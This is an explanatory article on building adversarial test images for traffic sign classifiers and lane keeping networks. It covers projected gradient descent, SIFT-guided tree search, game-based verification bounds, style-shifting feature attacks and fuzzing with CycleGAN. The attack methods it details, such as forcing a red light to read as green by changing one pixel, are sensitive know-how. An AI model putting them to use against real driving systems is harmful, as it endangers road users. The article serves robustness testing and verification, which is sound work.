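# Generating adversarial images from extracted features to test traffic sign and lane keeping networks

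## What is a feature-based test image, and what do the two kinds of network do?

Feature-based test generation is a way to check neural networks that work from images. A tester starts with a picture whose correct answer is known (the seed image), extracts some of its measurable properties (features), alters them, and builds a new picture from the result. If the correct answer still holds for the new picture and the network gets it wrong, the picture is an adversarial test image. Two standard driving applications are networks that recognise traffic signs and networks that keep a car in its lane. Both kinds learn their behaviour from examples, so engineers have no written rules to inspect and must do much of the checking by trying inputs.

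### A sign classifier and a steering network

A traffic sign classifier takes a small picture cropped to one sign, computes a confidence for every class in a fixed list, and returns the class with the highest confidence. Finding the sign in the full camera frame is a separate task called detection. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) survey attacks on both tasks in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* and find that classifiers remain the more common target.

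Many of these experiments use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, took its images from about ten hours of video, filmed from a car in Germany in daylight in March, October and November 2010. The set has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes, some as small as 15 by 15 pixels. They show only about 1,700 physical signs, because each sign contributes 30 images taken as the car passed it. The images of each sign are either all in the training set or all in the test set, so a network cannot score well by memorising a particular sign. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, report 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images.

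In the 2011 competition on this benchmark, a committee of convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across an image) classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, against 99.22% for the best human subject. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one right-of-way sign, so over-exposed that its yellow centre had mostly gone. The benchmark included that sign by chance. A tester who can over-expose images deliberately could check the other 42 classes for the same weakness, and could also test darkness, which the benchmark hardly covers because it was filmed by day.

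The lane keeping network instead outputs a steering command. At Nvidia, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a convolutional network to produce this command directly from a single frame from a front-facing camera. Their system, DAVE-2, is small by current standards, with nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. Its output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so driving straight gives zero instead of infinity. Left turns give negative values. Training minimised the mean squared error between this output and the human driver's command, using data drawn from about 72 hours of driving. Good drivers seldom stray from their lane, so the team added shifted and rotated views, each labelled with the command that would bring the car back within two seconds. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a study of how to test lane keeping,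 describes the same design with a steering angle as the output, as most testers do.

Unlike a steering network, a lane detector outputs the lane lines, and a separate controller then works out the steering. The network in *Lane detection in complex scenes based on end-to-end neural network* (2020), for instance, produces a probability map of the lines and predicts whether each line exists. In the example in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), the vision component estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and the difference between its heading and the lane's, and a fixed formula converts these two numbers into a steering angle. A tester can lay a detector's predicted lines over the picture and look for the mistake, which isn't possible with the single number a steering network outputs.

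Nvidia later moved partway towards the modular design. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the successor to DAVE-2 outputs lane boundaries and a trajectory for an independent controller to follow. Their reason was that the path a given steering angle produces depends on the vehicle and on the slope and surface of the road.

### Pixel noise and its limits

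An adversarial example, in the broad definition that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt, is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most research has used a narrower notion: an image that the network classifies correctly, plus a change too small to matter to a person. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the network and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

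maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Under this constraint, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common choice is 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps from black to full brightness in an ordinary digital image.

The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as a repeated update:

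xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The method moves each value a fixed step α in that direction, then the projection Π brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. These steps repeat. The procedure is called gradient descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. The method can be slow, since a reliable estimate of robustness may take thousands of iterations, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

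The ε-bound, however, is a poor model of the images a camera will capture. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one by any of the usual distance measures. Real stop signs blow over, and people deface them or hang bags on them. These changes don't fit within a small ε, and neither do changes in weather, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates with one traffic sign photographed in sunshine and in a snowstorm.

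*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested small classifiers for 14 classes of sign and found no evidence that training a network to withstand pixel noise also helps it in rain. In the heaviest of five grades of rain, a network trained against projected gradient descent with the 8/255 bound scored 54.0%, slightly below the 57.9% of a network with ordinary training. Networks trained on images from a learned model of rain reached 62.8%, and 70.2% when the training rain was lighter. The networks are tiny and work on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the figures themselves will not carry over to a production car.

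The robustness of the two GTSRB classifiers that Berghoff and colleagues examined depended heavily on the type of disturbance. Both stayed correct on at least 93.9% of images under random Gaussian noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness. Under worst-case bounded noise, one network stayed correct on about half the images, and the other, which was more accurate on clean data, on almost none. Stickers, which are common on city signs, also caused both networks to misclassify images very often. Testing with pixel noise can therefore expose a real weakness, but it doesn't replace testing with stickers.

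### Four kinds of feature and one procedure

Such changes require a description of the image above the level of single pixels, and researchers have used the word "feature" for four different descriptions.

Before deep learning, a feature in computer vision was usually a keypoint, a spot that stands out from its surroundings, such as the corner of a letter. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, record each keypoint as four numbers (two for position, one for size and one for the strength of the response) and use the keypoints to choose which pixels to alter. For people who train networks, a feature is more often an activation, the value that a unit inside the network takes for a given image. Bojarski and colleagues displayed the early activation channels of DAVE-2, which are grids of values that its filters produce. The channels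 clearly showed the outline of an unpaved road, but contained mostly noise when the input was a picture of a forest. Nobody had labelled road edges for the network.

The remaining two senses of "feature" come from image generation. A generative model builds pictures from a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and each coordinate of that code can serve as a feature, though it seldom has an obvious meaning. The space of all such codes is the latent space. In the other sense, a feature is a named attribute with a clear meaning, such as rust on a sign or the curvature of a road. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) arranges such attributes in a tree, so that a test can begin with "the vehicle in front" and narrow to its type or colour.

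The procedure is much the same whichever description a tester picks. The tester extracts the features of a seed image, changes one or more of them, turns the result back into an image, and runs the network under test on it. An oracle, the rule that decides whether the output counts as a failure, is then applied. The method of turning features back into an image varies most. With keypoints, the tester edits the pixels nearby and needs no generative model, but a latent code requires the model that decodes it.

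Suppose the seed is a GTSRB crop of a stop sign that the classifier gets right. An encoder reduces the crop to a few dozen numbers. The tester shifts one of them, and the decoder returns a stop sign with paler red and softer lettering, which the classifier labels "no entry". The seed's label was "stop", so the oracle records a failure, provided that a person would still read the new picture as a stop sign (the problem of validity).

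A lane keeping network might steer four degrees to the left on a frame from a gentle left-hand bend. To change the weather feature, a generative model repaints the dry road as a wet one in heavy rain and leaves the edges of the lane where they were. No human driver steered through this rainy frame, so there is no recorded angle to compare with. But the bend is unchanged, so the oracle can check that the two outputs agree within some tolerance. Testers call this requirement a metamorphic relation, and an output of one degree to the right would break it. Mozumder and colleagues start from the strict form of this relation, N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)), where N is the network and Δ changes feature f of image x.

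### The models that turn features back into images

Three families of generative model do most of the rendering. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, describes all three and lists poor outputs and heavy computation among the common complaints.

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder E compresses an image x into a code, and the decoder G rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the difference between x and G(E(x)). Because the code is much shorter than the image, it has to keep what matters most for the reconstruction. A plain autoencoder may leave gaps in its latent space (the space of codes), where codes decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder reduces this problem. Its encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate instead of a single value, and a penalty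 during training draws these distributions towards a standard normal distribution. Nearby codes then tend to decode to similar images, so a tester can move through the space in small steps. The decoded images are usually somewhat blurred, which can matter on a sign where one digit separates two speed limits.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but they compete. The generator G turns a random code z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Their training objective is

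min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E now stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and random codes z in the second. The generator improves by producing pictures that the discriminator accepts, and the results are often sharper than an autoencoder's. The basic design has no encoder, however. To start from a particular photograph, a tester must first search for a code that reproduces it. Alternatively, the tester can use a generator that takes the class as an extra input and begin from a random code; the correct answer is then the requested class. Some later variants, such as CycleGAN, take a whole picture as input and translate it, for example from a sunny road to a rainy one.

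Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, the model receives real images mixed with random noise, from a trace to almost pure noise, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a little over many steps, each of which can be steered by a text prompt. A tester can instead start from a seed image, add some noise, and then remove it under a prompt such as "heavy snow". Adding a little noise preserves the layout and changes mainly texture, while adding more allows a bigger change but is more likely to alter the sign or lane itself. Restricting the edit to a masked region lowers that risk.

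### What the tester wants, and what counts as failure

The term "adversarial" comes from security, but a tester's needs differ from an attacker's. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who has taken over one of a car's control units and can alter the camera image before it reaches the steering network. The attacker needs only one error at the right moment and wants the change to stay hidden. A tester can use visible changes, such as rust, but a single failure is of limited use unless it leads to a cause that engineers can fix. Mozumder and colleagues, for example, tested the requirement that a car should not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in its lane. They changed the colour of the vehicle in front and found that blue, green and teal consistently led to failures. Teal was not on their original list of colours; they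 identified it by analysing the failing images.

A classifier fails when it gives the wrong class. Stallkamp and colleagues weight every mistake equally, so reading one speed limit as another counts as much as missing a stop sign. The failure rate is the share of generated images that the network gets wrong. Berghoff and colleagues instead report the share of seed images for which the network classifies every variant tried correctly, counting only seeds that it classified correctly to begin with. If a tester makes 100 variants of one sign and the network misreads one, the failure rate is 1%, but the sign counts as not robust by the second measure.

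A steering network outputs an angle that hardly ever matches the human driver's exactly, so testers have to decide how large an error is too large. In one of their two experiments, Chernikova and colleagues sorted the angles into left, straight and right and treated the task as classification. In the other, they kept the angle and measured squared error. Small pixel changes moved one prediction from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, and in the worst case multiplied the squared error by 69. But the original errors were very small, so even a large ratio may not mean a large error, and two degrees for a single frame may or may not matter to a moving car. The result also depends on the choice of measure, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites evidence that mean absolute error tracks actual driving performance better than mean squared error does.

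The other option is to let the network drive and watch where the car goes. In the simulator for DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre. Each failure counted as six seconds of lost autonomy, their estimate of the time a human would need to take over, re-centre the car and hand back control. Ten failures in 600 seconds gave a score of 90%.

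## How do keypoints found in an image guide changes to its pixels?

A tester can use keypoints to decide where to change an image, but not what the change should be. Wicker and colleagues used this idea in a black-box test method, in which the tester submits images to the network and reads the confidences it returns, without access to its gradients or other internals. The method turns keypoints into a map of promising pixels, treats the choice among them as a game, and searches for the smallest set of changes that alters the predicted class.

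### From keypoints to a map of pixels

The keypoints come from the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), an algorithm David Lowe introduced in 1999 that uses no neural network. SIFT blurs the image by several different amounts and subtracts neighbouring copies. Blurring removes fine detail first, so each difference image contains mainly details of one size. A pixel becomes a keypoint if it is brighter or darker than all its neighbours, both in its own difference image and in the two with slightly more and slightly less blur. SIFT then halves the resolution and repeats the procedure to find larger details. Because it searches at many scales, it tends to find the same spots when the picture is enlarged or shrunk, and it also tends to find them when the picture is rotated.

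On a speed limit sign, the corners and ends of the digits would be likely keypoints. Write (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the position of keypoint i, sᵢ for its size and rᵢ for its response strength, which depends on how persistently the spot shows up across scales. Wicker and colleagues place a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over each keypoint. The horizontal part is

Gᵢ(x) = 1/√(2πsᵢ²) · exp( −(x − xᵢ)² / 2sᵢ² )

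and the vertical part has the same form. A pixel that lies one keypoint-size from the centre along one axis has exp(−½), or about 61%, of the density at the centre. At two keypoint-sizes the figure is 14%. The response strengths set the weight of each keypoint:

φᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

If an image has two keypoints with responses 3 and 1, the search initially chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. If the stronger one has a size of four pixels, its central pixel receives about 1% of the draws made around that keypoint, and the pixel four columns to the right receives about 0.6%.

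Together, the weighted bells form what Wicker and colleagues call a saliency distribution, which is high where the picture has prominent structure. Their formula for combining the bells multiplies them together. A Gaussian mixture, their name for the result, is normally a weighted sum:

G(x, y) = Σᵢ φᵢ · Gᵢ(x) · Gᵢ(y)

Multiplying two equally wide bells centred on columns 10 and 30, instead of adding them, gives a single bell centred on column 20, where the picture may show nothing of interest. The weights would also lose their effect, since they would only scale the whole product. In their appendix, however, Wicker and colleagues describe sampling a keypoint according to its weight and then sampling a pixel from that keypoint's distribution. This procedure matches the sum, so the printed product is probably a mistake.

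### A game with two players

Player I picks a keypoint. Player II picks pixels near it and chooses whether to raise or lower their values by a fixed amount τ. The players repeat this on the altered image until the network's answer changes (in a targeted test, to one particular wrong answer) or the image differs from the seed by more than a set limit d. In the experiments, player II changed one pixel per move and pushed its values to the top or bottom of their range.

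The reward at the end is one over the severity of the change:

R = 1 / sev(x′), where sev(x′) = ‖x − x′‖ₖ + e · ‖x − x′‖_H

The first term is an ordinary distance between the seed image x and the altered image x′. The second term compares their saliency distributions to approximate the difference a person would notice, and the constant e sets its weight. For their comparison with other attacks, Wicker and colleagues dropped the second term and counted the changed values, a measure known as the L0 distance. The reward is then 0.1 for ten changes and 0.2 for five.

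Player I always tries to maximise the reward. Player II may help player I, oppose it, or act as "nature" by drawing pixels at random from the saliency distribution. The game finds the least severe adversarial image if player II is helpful, and gives an upper limit on the severity if player II is hostile. Player II was helpful in all the reported experiments, so the game amounted to a single search with two choices per move.

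Nobody can try every sequence of moves. Wicker and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The seed image is the root of a tree, and each branch is a move. In each round, the search walks down to a position it has not yet explored, adds the possible next moves, and plays on at random from each until the game ends. The saliency distribution guides this random play. The search then passes the reward back up the path, so that every position j has an average reward r̄ⱼ and a count of visits nⱼ. On the way down, it favours branches with a high value of

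r̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the number of visits to the position above. Suppose that n is 100. One branch has had 50 visits and an average reward of 0.10, which corresponds to about ten changes. Another has had only 5 visits and an average of 0.05. Their values are 0.53 and 1.41, so the search turns to the neglected branch, in case its poor average was bad luck. After enough rounds it commits to the move with the best average and continues from there. The tester can stop it at any time and keep the best image so far.

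### What the search found

Wicker and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 images each from MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. With a limit of one minute per image, the search changed an average of 14.1 values on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. They compared this with two white-box attacks, which use the network's internals. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which treats the task as numerical optimisation, needed 8.5 changes on MNIST and 5.8 on CIFAR-10. The two variants of the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which ranks pixels by their influence on the network's output, needed 17 and 20 changes on MNIST, and 25 and 20 on CIFAR-10.

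The comparison is rough because Wicker and colleagues took the figures for the rival attacks from Carlini and Wagner's paper instead of rerunning them. The Carlini-Wagner figures also count pixels, while the others count values, and a colour pixel has three values. The 5.8 pixels for CIFAR-10 could therefore be between 5.8 and 17.4 values, so it is unclear which method made the smaller changes there.

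Wicker and colleagues' main driving result concerns traffic lights. Nexar, a company that turns smartphones into dashboard cameras, had held a public competition with 18,659 images labelled as showing a red light in the driving direction, a green light, or no light. Wicker and colleagues tested Alon Burg's network, which they describe as the winner, although Nexar lists Burg third, behind David Brailovsky and Guy Hadash. The competition rewarded small size as well as accuracy, and Burg's network had three convolutional layers and took up 1.2 megabytes. When they retrained it, its accuracy peaked at about 87% on test images.

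Each input to this network has 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 values. Changing an average of 4.85 of them altered the network's answer, and the search took 0.303 seconds per image. Wicker and colleagues then took the 500 images that the network did not already classify as green and forced that answer on every one, changing an average of 3.23 values. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 95% confidence. A traffic light may cover only a few pixels in a frame this small, so one pixel at full brightness could be a large part of the evidence available to the network. People can still read the altered images easily.

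In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that adversarial examples stop working once the camera's angle and distance vary. In reply, Wicker and colleagues photographed traffic lights in Oxford, altered one picture until the object detector YOLO misread it, printed the result and photographed the print from several positions. YOLO still labelled the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. Wicker and colleagues credit SIFT's insensitivity to scale and rotation, but this explanation is doubtful because SIFT may find the same keypoints in a rotated picture without YOLO making the same mistake. The test can refute a claim that such errors never survive a change of viewpoint, but it can't show how often they do, because it covers one altered picture and gives no failure rate.

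### From traffic lights to traffic signs

The abstract also lists an evaluation on traffic sign recognition, but neither the main text nor the appendices contain one. Results for signs came in a follow-up, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), in which Wu, Wicker and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on GTSRB and attacked it with a new tool, DeepGame. DeepGame divides the image into separate regions, and player I chooses among them. The regions can come from SIFT keypoints or from a measurement of how strongly each input value affects the network's answer. The worked GTSRB examples use the sensitivity measurement, so they are not results for the keypoint method.

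In one example, the network classified a "go right or straight" sign as "go left or straight" after a change to the image with a Euclidean distance of 0.88. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, this is less than the distance from changing one colour channel of one pixel from 0 to 1. In another example, the network classified an 80 speed limit sign as a pedestrian crossing sign.

Wu and colleagues also studied a version of the game in which player I tries to prevent an error by confining the changes to the part of the image that is hardest to exploit. They divided a 70 speed limit sign into ten regions and ranked them by sensitivity. In each of the five most sensitive regions, changing a single pixel was enough to cause a misreading. In at least one other region, the tree search could not cause an error within the permitted distance. These regional results are more useful to a tester than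 a single adversarial image because they show which parts of the sign the classifier relies on too heavily. Wu and colleagues give no failure rate for GTSRB, so their individual examples show that a sign classifier can fail in this way, but not how often.

SIFT has few details to detect in the smallest GTSRB crops. The documentation of *SafeCV*, the software for the 2017 method, describes a setting that enlarges images smaller than 50 by 50 pixels to get a good saliency distribution. Enlarging an image adds no information, so the keypoints on a tiny sign may depend partly on how the software fills in the extra pixels.

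Neither paper tests a lane keeping network. Wicker and colleagues suggest that the search would work for other kinds of network if the tester can divide the input into meaningful parts. For steering, the tester would also have to count an image as adversarial when the steering angle changes by more than a set limit, instead of when the class changes.

### When does finding nothing prove safety?

Finding a misclassified image proves that an adversarial example exists, but finding none could mean either that there are none or that the search stopped too early. Wicker and colleagues set out conditions under which finding none would prove that no adversarial example exists within distance d of the seed.

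The argument begins with a grid: all the images in which every value differs from the seed by a whole number of steps of size τ. Some sequence of moves leads to each of these images. A fully explored tree, with a helpful player II, therefore contains the least severe adversarial image on the grid. To deal with images between the grid points, the argument needs a Lipschitz constant h, which limits how fast the network's confidence N(x, c) in a class c can change:

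|N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| ≤ h · ‖x′ − x‖

Suppose the confidence must change by at least ℓ before the class does. Then every image within a distance ℓ/h of a grid image has the same class as that grid image. If τ ≤ 2ℓ/h, this includes every image within half a step of a grid image, so when no grid image is misclassified, every image within d is safe.

Half a step is too short, though. Wicker and colleagues measure distance by summing the changes to all the values. The centre of a grid cell is half a step from a corner along every axis, so with n values the distance is n times half a step. The quantity ℓ is also a problem, because two nearly identical images on either side of a class boundary can have nearly the same confidence, which would push ℓ towards zero.

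Wu and colleagues repaired both parts. They use the full diagonal of a grid cell, which is √n · τ for Euclidean distance, and replace ℓ with g, the lead of the top class over its closest rival at each grid image. The condition becomes

√n · τ ≤ 2g / (h₁ + h₂)

where h₁ is the Lipschitz constant for the top class and h₂ the largest one among its rivals. If this holds at every grid image, the smallest adversarial distance on the grid is at most half a diagonal larger than the true one. A colour sign of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 values, so √n is about 83. To take made-up figures, a lead of 0.4 and constants of 1 would require τ to be no more than 0.0048, which is barely coarser than the 1/255 steps of an ordinary digital image.

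The tree must also be explored in full, which its size makes impossible. The number of positions grows as n to the power of the number of moves. Wicker and colleagues estimate it at about 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for small images such as those in CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues give the same figure for GTSRB. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, the estimate is 50,000¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁷⁰. Wu and colleagues also state that their results do not extend to the L0 distance, so the guarantee does not cover the measure used in the main experiments.

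DeepGame therefore gradually tightens two bounds on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Tree search finds adversarial images, and the closest one so far gives the upper bound. A separate algorithm, admissible A*, explores the tree level by level to find the lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example can exist if the Lipschitz constant is correct. For one handwritten 4, the bounds reached 0.012 and 2.84. The lower bound corresponds to changing one pixel by three of its 255 brightness steps, and the upper bound to switching eight pixels from black to white. Almost every change of practical interest falls between them. Tightening the lower bound also slows as the tree grows, with single iterations going from minutes to hours.

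### Are salient places weak places?

Starting from keypoints makes sense if the places that stand out to a person are also the places where a network is easily misled. Wicker and colleagues call SIFT a reasonable proxy for human perception. But SIFT responds to local contrast, and a driver also recognises a sign by its overall shape and colour.

The successful searches are limited evidence for the assumption, because Wicker and colleagues expect the search to succeed even from random starting weights, only more slowly. They also warn against assuming that SIFT and a convolutional network detect the same features, so their search adjusts its weights in response to the network's outputs. Comparing keypoint weights with random weights under the same time limit would test the assumption, but they report no such comparison.

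Wu and colleagues reran SafeCV on MNIST and CIFAR-10 alongside DeepGame, which this time used regions based on the network's sensitivity. They counted the pixels each tool changed and only included images the network had classified correctly, since some tools score an initial mistake as an adversarial example at distance zero. SafeCV changed 27.96 pixels on average on MNIST and 9.19 on CIFAR-10, against 6.11 and 2.86 for DeepGame. This is some indirect evidence that a network's own sensitivity is a better guide to its weak spots than SIFT is. But the two tools also search differently, which could explain part of the gap, and JSMA, which also relies on the network's sensitivity, had to change more pixels than SafeCV on both sets.

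More recent work uses SIFT for defence. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) combines keypoints with a neural network because SIFT's descriptors, the lists of 128 numbers that describe the surroundings of each keypoint, stay fairly stable under small perturbations that greatly change a network's activations. A perturbation can therefore mislead a network while hardly changing the descriptors, which is evidence against the idea that SIFT and the network share their weaknesses. A harmful perturbation could still lie directly on a keypoint, so this doesn't show which pixels the network is most vulnerable to changes in.

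Keypoints are therefore a sensible first guess at which pixels to change when a tester can only query the network. A tester who can also inspect its internals has better guides, such as its activations.

### Proofs against changes to a few pixels

A later method can prove robustness under the L0 distance, which the Lipschitz argument could not cover. The proof must show that changing at most t pixels, by any amount, cannot alter the class. This is difficult because there are so many combinations of pixels. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and a 48 by 48 image of a sign has about 540 trillion.

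*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) builds on Calzone, an earlier tool that avoids checking each set of pixels separately. If a network's classification stays the same however a block of 40 pixels is changed, it also stays the same however any five pixels in that block are changed. Calzone chooses blocks that together contain every possible set of five pixels and tries to prove each block safe. If a proof fails, it divides the block into smaller ones, and it uses a slower, exact method once blocks are down to five pixels. Shapira and colleagues found collections with fewer blocks, which made verification 5.1 times as fast on average for five pixels and allowed some proofs for six.

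*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), the newest tool, groups combinations of changed pixels by how many must fall inside a chosen set, so that one proof can cover many combinations. On fully connected networks, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases for five pixels in an average of 75 seconds, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool. On convolutional networks, it verified 85.9% in an average of 151 seconds, compared with 61.4% for the earlier tool.

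These tools need the network's weights, so they can't replace a black-box search when a supplier keeps them secret. The experiments use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and include no traffic signs. The number of changed pixels is also still tiny compared with real damage, since a sticker over a tenth of a 48 by 48 pixel sign changes about 230 pixels.

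## How are features inside a network changed to make test images?

Rain, fading and glare change almost every pixel of a sign at once, so a search over a few pixels cannot reproduce them. Testers can make such changes by altering the activations inside a convolutional network. Each activation channel responds to one kind of pattern, and shifting a whole channel can change the colour or sharpness of the entire image. Testers have also used activations to reject images that differ too much from the seed image and to choose which images to mutate next. The activations often come from a separate network rather than the one under test.

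### Shifting the mean and spread of a channel

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) borrows an idea from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a chosen painter. Style transfer treats the mean and standard deviation of each activation channel as the picture's style, and the pattern of high and low values within the channel as its content. The attack changes the style but not the content.

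Suppose that a channel has mean μ and standard deviation σ. To give it a new mean μ′ and a new deviation σ′, the method replaces every activation b with

b′ = σ′ · (b − μ) / σ + μ′

A channel with only two activations, 2 and 6, has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the mean is changed to 5 and the standard deviation to 3, the lower activation stays at 3 · (2 − 4)/2 + 5 = 2 and the higher one becomes 3 · (6 − 4)/2 + 5 = 8. Each activation is still one standard deviation from the mean, so the pattern is preserved. The search may multiply or divide each mean and standard deviation by at most 1.5 when any wrong class counts as a success, and by at most 2 when the attack targets a particular wrong class. The example multiplies the mean by 1.25 and the standard deviation by 1.5, so it is just within the first limit.

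A decoder then turns the altered activations into a picture. The encoder that produces the activations is the first few layers of VGG-19, a widely used 19-layer image classifier. To train the decoder, Xu and colleagues took pairs of images from the same class and gave the activations of the first image the means and standard deviations of the second. The decoder learned to produce a picture with the content of the first image and the style of the second. During the attack, the encoder and decoder stay fixed. The search follows gradients through the network under test to find means and standard deviations that make that network err, and a second term in the loss penalises pictures that the decoder has rendered poorly.

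The attack worked even on networks trained to withstand pixel noise. One such network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.97% on ordinary images, 54.02% after projected gradient descent and 8.64% after the style attack. Passing the images through the decoder without changing their style left accuracy at 84.01%, so poor reconstruction does not explain the errors. In a separate study, 110 people saw pairs of original and altered images for three seconds each and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered image 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. The participants did not identify what the pictures showed.

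Xu and colleagues also found that training against projected gradient descent gave no protection from the style attack, while training on style-shifted images reduced the attack's success rate by 27%. In the sign experiments by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, training against projected gradient descent similarly gave no protection from rain.

The method assumes that two images of the same class differ only in style. This is doubtful for photographs of dogs, which differ in pose and breed, but more plausible for stop signs, which share one design. A second version of the attack searches only mixtures of the styles of a few chosen images. It might suit signs particularly well, because a tester could supply signs photographed at dusk, in rain and in glare.

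### Interrupting a decoder

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, start from a latent code z₀ and stop the decoder partway through its work. They add a perturbation p to the activations at that point, and the remaining layers finish the picture:

x = D₂( D₁(z₀) + p )

D₁ is the first part of the decoder and D₂ is the rest. If the interruption comes at the beginning, p changes the latent code, and even a small change may turn the object into something else. If it comes at the end, p is ordinary pixel noise. Interruptions in between tend to change recognisable properties, such as the length of a bird's beak or a green tint.

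The goal of the search is to find the misclassified image closest to the seed. It starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the seed, pulling back whenever the classification would become correct. The tester can therefore stop at any time with a working adversarial image, and doesn't have to choose a limit ε in advance.

Xu and colleagues apply the same two adjustments across a whole channel, which suits a change in lighting. The perturbation p is more flexible because it can act on a single place in the channel. It is also more likely to change the correct answer, since it could in principle alter one digit of a speed limit.

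Čermák and Adam measured closeness partly by the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to rearrange the brightness of one image into that of the other. A shift of one pixel is small by this measure, as it is to a person. On 90 handwritten digits, the version of their attack that minimised Wasserstein distance reached an average of 0.08, against 1.77 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The order was reversed for Euclidean distance, with 20.87 for their attack and 7.85 for Carlini-Wagner.

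The method can only alter pictures that the decoder can reproduce. In the digit experiments, the seeds were decoder outputs. If a photograph shows a sign with an unusual sticker, the decoder might omit the sticker before testing begins.

### Rejecting images that drift too far

*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) uses activations differently, to choose which generated images to keep. It adapts fuzzing, a software testing technique that repeatedly mutates inputs and saves the promising ones for further mutation. To produce the mutations, Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione divided a dataset into two groups, such as horses and deer, and trained CycleGAN to translate pictures between them. The model translates a seed image into the other group and back, and the resulting picture, which differs slightly from the seed, is the candidate test image.

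VGG-19 then reduces the seed and the candidate to lists of 4,096 numbers, u and v. The filter compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.9. For (3, 4) and (4, 0), it is 0.6, so the filter would reject the candidate. CAGFuzz keeps the five most similar candidates from each seed.

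Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each of three datasets from seed images that the networks had classified correctly. The networks misclassified 45% of the generated images for MNIST, 14% for CIFAR-10 and 36% for ImageNet, 1,898 in all. Ordinary image transformations produced 1,319 errors. Zhang and colleagues used these transformations in place of DeepHunter, an earlier fuzzer whose code was not public. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, produced 509 errors, and DeepXplore, the 2017 system that introduced neuron coverage, produced 72.

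These counts depend on the assumption that an image with similar deep features still deserves its label. Zhang and colleagues treat the similarity as confirmation, but VGG-19 is itself a neural network and has its own weaknesses. The assumption is especially risky for traffic signs because VGG-19 was trained on ImageNet, which has no separate categories for different speed limits. A 30 sign that had turned into an 80 might well pass the filter. Later studies of invalid images have examined this kind of problem directly.

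### Choosing what to mutate next

CAGFuzz also uses activations as a guide, but takes them from the network under test. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a seed image activates 32 of a network's 100 neurons and the mutated image activates 35, so the mutated image goes back into the pool for further mutation.

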